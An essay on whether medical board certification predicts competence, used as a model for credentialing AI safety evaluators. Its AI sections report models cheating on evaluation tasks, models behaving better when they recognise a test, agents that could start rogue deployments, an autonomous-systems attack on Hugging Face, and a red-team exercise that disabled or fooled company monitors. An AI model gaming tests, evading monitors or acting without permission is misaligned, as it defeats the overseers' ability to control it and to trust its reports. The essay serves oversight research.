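# Does board certification predict competence? Medical specialty credentials as a model for certifying AI safety evaluators

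## Credentials, how their worth is measured, and what AI safety evaluators do

A professional credential is an authority's statement that a person is fit to do a certain job. Medicine has one of the oldest and most elaborate credential systems. In the US and the UK, a doctor needs a licence to practise and becomes a specialist only after years of supervised hospital work and a series of examinations. AI safety evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards or harmful tendencies, have nothing comparable. Until recently they worked by private arrangement with a handful of companies, and certification hardly mattered.

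Laws in Illinois and California now provide for outside auditors of the companies that train the most capable models, and a UK consortium is planning an AI assurance profession. Lawmakers want these auditors to be competent, but nobody has settled how they should show it. In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described lawmakers as still learning about the job. Medicine is useful here more for its decades of research into whether passing its exams predicts competence than for the exams themselves, which test medical knowledge.

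### Licence, certificate and accreditation

A licence is legal permission to practise, and treating patients without one is an offence. A certificate is a formal statement that its holder has met some standard, and the law may not require one. Accreditation is approval of an organisation or training programme, never of a person.

| | What it attests | Who grants it in the US | Who grants it in the UK |
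|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Legal permission to practise | State medical boards | General Medical Council (GMC) |
| Specialist certificate | Completed training and passed examinations | Specialty boards, such as the American Board of Internal Medicine | The GMC, after examinations that the medical royal colleges set |
| Accreditation | A training programme meets the required standard | Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) | The GMC, which approves training programmes |

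A licensed US doctor may generally practise cardiology without a board certificate. The pressure to get one comes mostly from hospitals and insurers, many of which ask for it. In the UK, the specialist certificate is closer to a legal requirement, because the National Health Service cannot appoint a doctor to a permanent consultant post unless the doctor is on the General Medical Council's specialist register.

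The ACGME inspects residency programmes, the years of supervised, paid hospital training that follow US medical school, but does not examine the residents. A weak trainee can therefore complete a well-run programme, and the board examination is partly meant to identify such trainees. Similarly, a government that wants good AI evaluators could license individuals, leave certification to a private board, or accredit the organisations that employ evaluators and trust them to hire well.

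### Predictive validity and its yardsticks

Predictive validity is how well a test score or credential predicts later performance on the job. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, r, which is 0 when the score carries no information about performance and 1 when performance rises in exact step with the score. Getting scores is easy compared with measuring performance, which medical researchers have mostly done in four ways.

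Everybody cares about patient outcomes, such as deaths and complications, but they are a very noisy measure of any one doctor. Suppose 2% of patients die after a certain operation on average, and a surgeon with a 4% death rate performs it 100 times. There is still about a 23% chance that two or fewer of those patients die, which would make the surgeon look no worse than average. Outcome studies therefore need many doctors or many patients to detect a difference.

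Process measures record whether a doctor did the right thing, such as ordering an eye examination for a diabetic patient or prescribing the recommended drug after a heart attack. These measures are plentiful and largely under the doctor's control, but a doctor can meet all of them and still miss a diagnosis.

Licence actions are a regulator's sanctions, such as suspension. They come from someone other than the examiner, which is an advantage, but they are rare. Regulators also impose many of them for fraud, drinking or misconduct, which a knowledge test is unlikely to predict.

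Comparing a credential with later examination results is the easiest way to measure its worth, but also the weakest. People who are good at examinations tend to do well on both the certifying examination and later ones, so a high correlation may reflect little more than test-taking skill.

### Confounding

A raw comparison between certified and uncertified doctors also reflects differences in their patients and hospitals, which are not randomly assigned. Suppose 8% of patients die at one hospital and 12% at another, regardless of which doctor treats them. If certified doctors see 80% of their patients at the better hospital and uncertified doctors see only 40% of theirs there, the death rates are 8.8% and 10.4%. Certification appears to save 16 lives per thousand patients, although the two groups are equally skilled.

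Patient mix can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If the sickest patients go to the most qualified specialists, those specialists will have more deaths, and the data may hide a real advantage or make it look like a disadvantage. Researchers adjust for age, diagnosis and other illnesses, but they can adjust only for what the records contain. A stronger design compares doctors within the same hospital, ideally one where patients are treated by whichever doctor is on duty.

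### Range restriction

Another distortion makes credentials look less predictive than they are. Researchers can follow only the people who passed, because those who failed never practise as specialists or practise where researchers can't observe them. The people who passed have similar scores, which weakens the measured correlation between scores and performance. For the same reason, height would predict success rather poorly in a study of professional basketball players.

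The standard correction assumes that performance rises with the score along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line among those who passed and those who did not. Call the slope of the line b, the scatter σ, and the spread of scores in the selected group s. The observed correlation is then

r = bs / √(b²s² + σ²).

In the whole group of candidates the spread is larger by a factor u, the unrestricted spread divided by the restricted one. Put us in place of s, eliminate b and σ, and the corrected correlation is

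r' = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

With r = 0.20 and u = 1.5, the top of the fraction is 0.30 and the bottom is √1.05, or about 1.025, so r' is about 0.29. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that about 56% of candidates who score above the median also perform above it. At 0.29 the share is about 59%, and with no correlation it would be 50%. The correction matters, but scores are still a weak predictor of performance after it.

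The correction also assumes that the straight line relating scores to performance continues below the pass mark. That is a guess, because nobody has seen how the people who failed would have performed. And if selectors chose people partly on interviews or references, this version of the formula does not strictly apply. A corrected figure is therefore best read beside the raw one.

### What an AI safety evaluator does

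An evaluation begins with the choice of a threat. Nobody can test whether a model is safe in general, but a team can test whether it is able to break into a network or plan laboratory work on a virus. For its GPT-5 model, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous work, scheming and the subversion of oversight, the planning of wet-lab experiments, and offensive hacking. (Scheming means that a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.)

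The evaluator then builds tasks that stand in for the threat, but these can easily measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, gives the example of a biology test whose questions about pathogens may measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. Similarly, a model may do well on hacking puzzles but poorly at real attacks. If the tasks are too hard, the model fails them all and the evaluator misses dangerous abilities the model already has.

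METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has built many such tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR made with the research group Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the source code. Current agents can recreate some programs that would take a person weeks.

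Next the evaluator has to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. If a model fails a test because the tester set it up badly, the result is falsely reassuring. Much depends on the harness, the software that lets the model use tools and keep track of a long task. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported.

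Good elicitation requires the developer's help. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. METR also has to trust the developer on some points. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR ran checks to avoid badly underestimating the model. Many of these checks, and therefore part of METR's verdict, relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR had missed no elicitation technique and that the model was not especially prone to hiding its abilities.

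Test awareness is also a bigger problem for AI safety evaluators than for medical examiners. Medical candidates know they are being examined, but this does limited harm because the examiner wants to see what they can do. An evaluator often wants to know what a model would do when it believes nobody is checking, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Evaluators look for signs of this awareness in the raw chain of thought and try to make their scenarios harder to distinguish from ordinary use, but neither method is conclusive.

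Interpretation can change the result more than any of this. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an agent succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours, beyond the range where METR trusts its test, if it counted them as successes. Deciding which figure to report, if either, takes a kind of judgement that would be hard to test with multiple-choice questions.

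The evaluator writes the report last and may not control all of it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

Testing finished models is now only part of an AI safety evaluator's job. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late, because a model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, and that the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. The post cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose much earlier in development than any final test.

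METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this wider question at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR's *Updates* describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, that also found new vulnerabilities.

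### Testing a model and auditing a company

Someone auditing compliance with a safety plan takes the developer's plan, or a legal standard, as given and checks whether the company followed it. This includes checking whether the company ran the promised tests before release, whether the safeguards are in place, and whether the records show who approved what. The work takes different skills from designing hacking tasks, so a person could be good at one and bad at the other.

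*Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (Bogen, 2025), found that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. The report sorts assessments by how open-ended they are, from a broad search for unforeseen harms to a check against one defined requirement, and separately by how independent the assessor is. "Red-teaming" can mean either a search for unknown harms, which calls for a wide range of testers with few constraints, or a test of one safeguard, which calls for specialists. The Frontier Model Forum leaves compliance assessment out of its account of third-party testing. An employer or regulator would learn very little from a credential for "AI auditors" that did not specify which kinds of assessment it covered.

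Some of the work falls between science and auditing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's reasoning and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Judging the risk needed a scientist, and although checking the threshold looks like an auditor's job, it took the same scientific evidence.

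Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes on AI risk, thinks people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Five days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed assessments that would verify or falsify developers' safety claims. The proposal supplies at least a format for the missing claims, but not the missing methods. Cotra's objection about methods therefore stands, and it matters for certification because an examination board needs some agreement on what the right answers are.

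### Who does this work in late 2026

A few organisations, chosen by the developers, do most independent AI safety evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and to be independent, which among other things rules out holding equity in the company.

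Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls within those categories. Anthropic likens the arrangement to resident bank examiners, which is generous because a bank does not choose its examiner.

The redactions can be heavy. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. An outsider trying to judge the evaluators' skill from the report would therefore lack most of the evidence they reasoned from.

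OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are to assess four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert oversight and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that Goodfire's work looked a lot like contract work, but he called all four assessors good picks.

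Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The nonprofit's staff get six weeks, from early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the grading). Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

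Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot is not comparable to that access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

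No step in this chain corresponds to a board examination. The developer chooses an organisation, which hires much as a research laboratory would. METR, for example, reports hiring researchers out of top PhD programmes and moving some of its strongest contractors into permanent jobs. It accepts access and free use of models, but no payment for its assessments. Donations fund its work, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's main qualification is its record of evaluations. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports since March 2023, twelve in partnership with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, with no company involvement.

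## US internal medicine: examination scores and patient deaths

Some of the strongest evidence that a board examination predicts how patients fare comes from internal medicine, the specialty that treats adults for illnesses such as pneumonia, diabetes and heart failure. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), a private nonprofit, has certified internists since 1936, and roughly a quarter of all board-certified doctors in the US hold its certificates. ABIM keeps internists' examination scores, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, has records of which patients died. Researchers can link the two sets of records to test whether patients of higher-scoring internists are less likely to die.

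### Who sits the examination and what it contains

Under ABIM's *Eligibility for Certification and Board Policies*, a candidate needs 36 months of residency, including at least 30 months of clinical work. ABIM's *Confirm Your Eligibility for Internal Medicine Certification* also requires an unrestricted state licence. ABIM does not observe candidates treating patients. Under its *Disclosure of Performance Information*, the residency programme judges a trainee's clinical competence and ethical behaviour, and the programme director attests to the trainee's competence. Certification therefore depends on both the director's attestation and an examination, and ABIM controls only the examination.

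The examination has 240 multiple-choice questions in four blocks of up to two hours each, according to Rosh Review's *How to Study for the ABIM Certification Exam in 2026*. Only 205 count toward the score, because the other 35 are new questions being tested, and candidates cannot tell which they are. Most questions describe a patient and ask for the single best answer. According to ABIM's *Exam Development Process*, certified internists write the questions to fit a published plan of topics, and a committee of other internists approves them.

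After each exam, ABIM looks for questions that candidates complained about or answered in unusual patterns, and throws out any whose correct answer has changed with new research. This works because internists agree on the right answer to most questions. Cotra finds that AI auditing lacks this kind of agreement.

### How experts set the pass mark

ABIM sets the pass mark with a method that William Angoff described in 1971. For each examination, it brings together about 30 doctors who spend at least half their time treating patients and splits them into three panels (ABIM *News & Notes*, 2024). After a day of training, the doctors try to picture a borderline candidate, someone who knows just enough to deserve a certificate. For each question, they estimate what share of borderline candidates would answer correctly. The sum of a doctor's estimates is the score that doctor expects a borderline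 candidate to get. ABIM averages these scores within each panel and combines the three panels' results.

Suppose three experts judge a test of five questions:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
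| Expected score | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The recommended pass mark is 3.1 out of 5, or 62%. On an examination with 205 scored questions, that would be about 127 correct answers.

The experts recommend a pass mark, but ABIM's specialty board for internal medicine sets it. The board also considers surveys and conversations about how a change would affect doctors and patients. There is no quota, so in theory everyone could pass. The pass mark stays fixed for some years, while the pass rate varies with the quality of the candidates.

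This procedure uses no patient data. The experts predict how an imaginary doctor would answer, and ABIM itself calls imagining that doctor "by far the most difficult task" they face. If the panels are all somewhat too strict or too lenient, the procedure has no data on deaths to correct them. The Angoff method produces a careful consensus about what an internist ought to know, which is a reasonable thing to certify, but it does not test whether patients are safer with doctors just above the passing score than with doctors just below it.

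Nearly all doctors eventually pass the examination. ABIM (2026) counted 10,743 first-time candidates in 2025. BoardVitals' *2025 ABIM Pass Rates* gives their pass rate as 86%, so about 1,500 failed. Candidates have seven years from the end of training to pass, and most who fail try again. Among the doctors whose seven years ran out in 2025, 99% had passed. ABIM (2025) reported that 141 doctors ran out of time in 2024.

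Some of those late passes are due to luck. ABIM's *How Exams Are Scored* gives the standard error of an average candidate's score as 12 points, on a scale from 200 to 800. If the error is about the same near the pass mark, a candidate whose true level is 12 points below it, and who learns nothing between attempts, has a 16% chance of passing any one attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least one of three. Most people who fail presumably study before they try again, and making them study may be the most useful effect of the pass mark.

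### Comparing doctors in the same hospital

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study comparing examination scores with patient deaths. It covered 6,898 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in looking after hospital inpatients, who had finished residency between 2016 and 2018. They treated Medicare patients during 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019. Half the patients were 79 or older.

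Several doctors usually see a hospital patient, so the researchers assigned each patient to the doctor with the most recorded visits during the stay, according to FMRead's summary of the paper. They also excluded planned admissions, where patients and doctors may have chosen each other, and patients already in hospice care.

The statistical model gave each hospital its own baseline, so it compared doctors with colleagues in the same hospital. This removes the most obvious source of confounding, which is that high scorers may get jobs at better hospitals. The model also adjusted for patients' characteristics, doctors' years of experience and the calendar year.

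They then compared the patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter with those of doctors in the bottom quarter. The last column below shows the absolute differences, calculated from the relative differences and the average rate for each outcome.

| Outcome | Average rate | Top quarter against bottom quarter (95% interval) | Difference per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower (3.1 to 13.0) | 2.8 fewer |
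| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower (5.7 to 13.0) | 5.2 fewer |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower (0.4 to 6.7) | 3.1 fewer |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | No association | None detected |

The 8% reduction in deaths is small in absolute terms but still worthwhile. It amounts to about 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from about one to between four and five. If bottom-quarter doctors treated a quarter of the patients in the study, and the whole difference were due to the doctors, about 320 more of those patients would have survived the week had their doctors performed like the top quarter.

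The absolute reduction in deaths is similar at seven days (2.8 per thousand) and 30 days (3.1 per thousand), but the relative reduction is much smaller at 30 days. Most likely, the difference arises in the first week, and later deaths, which have little to do with the hospitalist, then make it smaller in relative terms. For readmissions, an early gap of five per thousand had disappeared or become undetectable by 30 days, so higher-scoring doctors may have postponed some readmissions without preventing them.

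No hospital could have identified its bottom-quarter doctors by counting deaths. The average doctor in the study had 66 of these hospital stays, with two or three deaths within a week, and the difference between a top-quarter and a bottom-quarter doctor over 66 stays is about a fifth of a death. Even a weak predictor like an examination score therefore gives an employer information about a new doctor that the doctor's own record will not provide for many years. It would also be hard to validate an examination for AI safety evaluators against outcomes, because there are few evaluators and nobody keeps a register of the dangers they missed.

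### Passing or scoring well

Gray and colleagues compared doctors with high examination scores to doctors with low scores, nearly all of whom also ended up certified. They did not compare doctors who passed with doctors who failed, although a certificate shows an employer only that a doctor passed.

Accounts of the study differ on whether the bottom quarter included anyone who had failed. Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024) says the bottom 25% "was still a passing grade". But ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) says the quarters included everyone who took the examination, and FMRead reports that the researchers used first-attempt scores. If both are right, Medical Xpress is wrong, because some candidates fail at the first attempt. In recent years 11 to 14% have done so, and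 at that rate they would make up around half of the bottom quarter.

On that reading, the study contains some information about people below the pass mark, which is unusual. Range restriction is a mild problem when 99% of candidates eventually pass, although medical school and the licensing examinations have already removed many weaker candidates. But comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter cannot show whether the risk of death rises steadily as scores fall or jumps somewhere near the pass mark. If it rises steadily, 62% is no better a pass mark than 58% or 66%, and a certificate that records only "passed" discards most of the information in the score.

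A better test of the certificate would compare doctors who narrowly passed on their first attempt with doctors who narrowly failed. The two groups know almost the same amount, so a difference in their patients' outcomes would have to come from the extra study, the delay in certification, or the jobs open to them afterwards.

### Supervisors' ratings

Gray and colleagues also tested whether supervisors' ratings, the other half of the credential, predicted patient outcomes. Residency programmes periodically rate each resident on a national scale of "milestones", and the researchers used the ratings from the end of training. The seven-day death rate was 2.7% higher for patients of doctors with high overall ratings than for patients of doctors with low ones, with an interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. The researchers found no link with any other outcome either. The rating for medical knowledge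 alone, which is meant to measure the same thing as the examination, was no better a predictor.

The interval is wide enough to include a modest benefit from high ratings, so the result does not prove that ratings are useless. The examination's advantage is probably real, though the groups were not defined in the same way. One significant result and one non-significant result can differ by chance, but a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent puts the gap between them at a little over two standard errors.

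Part of the reason may be that programmes use the scale differently. *Program Effects as a Source of Construct-Irrelevant Variance in ACGME Milestone Ratings* reports that some programmes rated their residents' medical knowledge well below what the residents' certification scores would suggest. Hospitals hire from many programmes, so a good resident who was rated strictly can have the same rating as a mediocre one who was rated generously.

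Deaths may also be the wrong measure for much of what supervisors see. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* followed new primary care doctors into their first year of practice and found that ratings for professionalism and communication did correlate with what patients later reported about how the doctors behaved and communicated. A multiple-choice examination is unlikely to measure those qualities.

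### Earlier studies

Researchers had been looking for a link between certification and outcomes for decades, with mixed results. Sharp and colleagues (2002), in *Specialty Board Certification and Clinical Outcomes*, searched the literature and found 13 usable papers with 33 findings. Certification was associated with better outcomes in 16 findings, worse outcomes in three and no difference in 14. The three unfavourable findings came from papers that adjusted poorly for how ill the patients were. The count probably understates the case for certification, because it gives a small study that detected nothing the same weight as a large study that detected something. However, several of the reviewers worked for the American Board of Medical Specialties, the umbrella body of the boards.

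In the same year Norcini, Lipner and Kimball, who had all worked for ABIM, published *Certifying Examination Performance and Patient Outcomes Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a study of heart attack patients in Pennsylvania. After adjustment, patients of certified doctors had a death rate 19% lower than those of uncertified doctors. This comparison is closer than Gray's to what a hospital wants to know when it asks for a certificate. It is also more easily confounded, because uncertified doctors are a mixed group who may differ from certified ones in training, age and where they work.

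However, a literature review from Texas Tech University, outside the board, found no strong support for the assumption that certified or recertified internists have better patient outcomes (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013, *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*).

John Norcini returned to Pennsylvania two decades later with a different examination. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is the three-part test that most doctors take for their licence, before they sit any board's examination. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) summarises the design: nearly 200,000 hospital stays over three years, with more than 1,750 family doctors and general internists and five common diagnoses. Each standard deviation in a doctor's average score went with odds of death in hospital about 5.5% lower. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two thirds of doctors score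 within one of the average.)

The most thorough published criticism came from Bryan Carmody, a physician who writes about medical training, in The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*. Carmody objected that the study excluded patients who moved between hospitals and doctors who called themselves hospitalists, an odd choice in a study of hospital deaths. Even large differences in scores were associated with a difference in mortality of only about 0.2 percentage points. The study had compared the effect to that of low-dose aspirin in people who have already had a heart attack or stroke. Both descriptions seem fair, since aspirin's benefit is also small for any one patient but substantial across a large population.

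Carmody's main objection was that medicine is a team effort, so nobody can credit a patient's survival to one doctor. This objection is weaker than Carmody thought. If researchers often attribute patients to the wrong doctor more or less at random, the measured link between scores and deaths weakens, so they are more likely to miss a real effect than to find a false one. The error could create a false link only if high scorers also tended to have better colleagues. That is plausible when researchers compare doctors across hospitals, but less so when they compare doctors within the same hospital, as Gray's study did.

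The point about confounding is harder to answer. In the licensing study, having a female doctor was associated with an 18% reduction in the odds of death, far more than the reduction associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the score. Carmody also pointed out that residency programmes use licensing scores to choose residents. A student with slightly higher scores may get a better residency and then a better job, which could explain why higher scores predict fewer deaths. ABIM's examination comes after residency, so its scores cannot affect where doctors train, but people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the same confounding could affect ABIM's results.

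Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the Pennsylvania data with a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Their sample had 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. About 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death lay between doctors and 12% between hospitals, so most of it lay between patients. Even a perfect measure of doctors' skill could therefore explain only a small part of the variation in deaths. After adjustment, a licensing score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, this is between one and two fewer deaths per thousand patients.

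The reanalysis included board certification as a separate yes-or-no variable. With the licensing score held constant, the odds of death were about 13% lower for patients of certified doctors, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect, and the researchers dropped certification from their final model. The reanalysis detected a link between deaths and licensing scores but not certification, though it does not rule out a useful effect of certification.

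The licensing result looks bigger than Gray's when both are put on the same scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter, so Gray's 8% is roughly 3% per standard deviation. Both figures are uncertain enough that they may not differ. If they do, one explanation is that Gray compared doctors only with others in the same hospital, while in Abulela's model some of the differences between hospitals affect the estimate for the score.

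### Examiners who study their own examinations

Several ABIM employees co-wrote the 2024 study, including its lead author, Bradley Gray. Another co-author, Rebecca Lipner, is ABIM's senior vice-president for assessment and research and also co-wrote the 2002 heart attack study. A third, Furman McDonald, became ABIM's chief executive four months after the 2024 paper appeared. Similarly, staff of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the licensing examination, took part in both the original Pennsylvania study, which candidates' registration fees funded, and its reanalysis. The reanalysis is therefore more a check on the original study's statistics than an independent replication.

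This is no reason to doubt the raw data. Medicare recorded the deaths for its own purposes, and the doctors took the examination before treating most of these patients. Bruce Landon and Jennifer Stevens, two of the six authors, work at Harvard Medical School and its teaching hospital Beth Israel Deaconess. *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, reviewed the paper.

The employment matters more for the many small decisions researchers make, such as which patients to exclude, what to adjust for and which outcome to put first. The Sheriff of Sodium cites an experiment in which 29 research teams used the same data to answer whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Gray and colleagues made death within seven days a primary outcome, and their headline result was an 8% reduction. If they had used death within 30 days instead,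 the headline would have been a 3.5% reduction, with a confidence interval that almost touches zero. There may be good medical reasons for their choice, and the absolute difference is much the same either way. But outsiders cannot test the alternatives, because the boards hold the scores.

ABIM's interest also shows in how its people describe the results. According to its press release, "you can draw a straight line" from good examination performance to good patient outcomes. Gray added that a standardised examination can give more meaningful feedback than evaluators' subjective judgements, however well constructed. The first claim goes well beyond a comparison between two quarters of doctors ranked by score. The second extends a null result for deaths in hospital to supervisors' ratings in general, which is hard to reconcile with the patient surveys.

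### Knowledge, or something that goes with it

Landon said the results confirm that the examination measures "knowledge that directly translates into improved outcomes for patients". This is a causal claim, but the study was observational.

Several details fit this explanation. Nearly all of the difference in deaths appeared in the first week, when a hospitalist makes the diagnosis and starts treatment. Doctors who scored in the top quarter called in other specialists 2.4% more often, which might mean they were better at recognising when a patient needed one. ABIM (2025) has since reported that patients of hospitalists with higher scores on its continuing assessment for already certified doctors also had fewer early deaths and readmissions.

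But quicker or more conscientious doctors would produce the same pattern. They would probably score well, notice a deteriorating patient sooner and ask for help when needed, even if the facts in the examination contributed nothing. Comparing doctors within a hospital does not rule this out, because doctors in the same hospital also differ in these traits. Nor does it account for how the hospital assigns patients. Hospitalists mostly treat whoever arrives during their shift, which reduces this problem, but a hospital may still give its weaker doctors more night shifts or fewer of the hardest cases. The most convincing test would be an experiment that taught some randomly chosen doctors more of what the examination covers and then counted deaths, but it would have to be very large to detect a difference of three deaths per thousand.

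A hospital choosing between two new doctors can use their examination scores whether studying makes doctors more careful or careful doctors simply score higher. A board that sends 1,500 people a year back to study, however, is assuming that the extra study improves their care. If high scores mainly reflect carefulness that doctors already had, the extra months of study raise their scores but do little for their patients.

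## US residency training: where doctors train and how supervisors rate them

Internists take the board examination in one day, after three years of residency. Specialists presumably learn most of their skills during residency. An employer assessing that training can look at the programme's name and its supervisors' ratings. In internal medicine, those ratings did not predict deaths among hospital patients, and in surgery they have been only slightly more predictive. The programme's name looks like a stronger predictor, though the best-known study did not test it the way an employer would use it.

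### How residents earn independence

Each residency programme must work under one accredited "sponsoring institution", which provides its money, staff and clinical resources, according to ACGME's *Impact Statement* (2026) on rules proposed for July 2027. ACGME's *Guide to the Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2025) covers supervision, evaluation, residents who fail to progress, and how many graduates pass their board examinations. A programme that doesn't meet the requirements can face probation or lose its accreditation.

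Programmes in surgical specialties must also provide a minimum number of cases. An obstetrics resident needs at least 200 spontaneous vaginal deliveries, 145 caesareans and 15 deliveries with forceps or a vacuum cup, according to ACGME's *Case Log Information* (2022). The average graduate of 2024 logged 285 spontaneous deliveries and 225 caesareans. But *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* reports that deliveries with instruments fell every year from 2018 to 2024, to an average of about 20. The log records only that a resident did the delivery, so a resident who needs 30 deliveries with instruments to become safe still meets the requirement at 15.

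Residents gain independence in stages. First-year residents must start under direct supervision, which ACGME defines as having the senior doctor physically present with the resident and the patient. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is elsewhere but immediately available. In the last stage, called "oversight", the senior doctor reviews the care afterwards. This stage can be hard to reach in surgery, where the American College of Surgeons lists federal rules on the role of residents as one barrier to giving them autonomy. Some surgeons may therefore graduate before they first operate without a senior colleague at hand.

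### How committees produce milestone ratings

Twice a year, each programme's clinical competency committee, a group of its teaching doctors, rates every resident on milestones in six areas: patient care, medical knowledge, professionalism, communication, learning from one's own practice, and working within the health system. Each specialty divides these areas further. Vascular surgery has 31 ratings, each on a five-point scale where level 4 means ready for unsupervised practice (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024, *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*).

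The committee is supposed to compare each resident with a written description of competence. *ACGME Milestones in the Real World* reports interviews with committee members about how they rated residents in practice. The members had no formal training in rating. They averaged the assessments they had and compared the result with the resident's peers and time in training. Where they had no data, they assumed average performance, so a resident could receive an average rating for a skill nobody had watched them perform.

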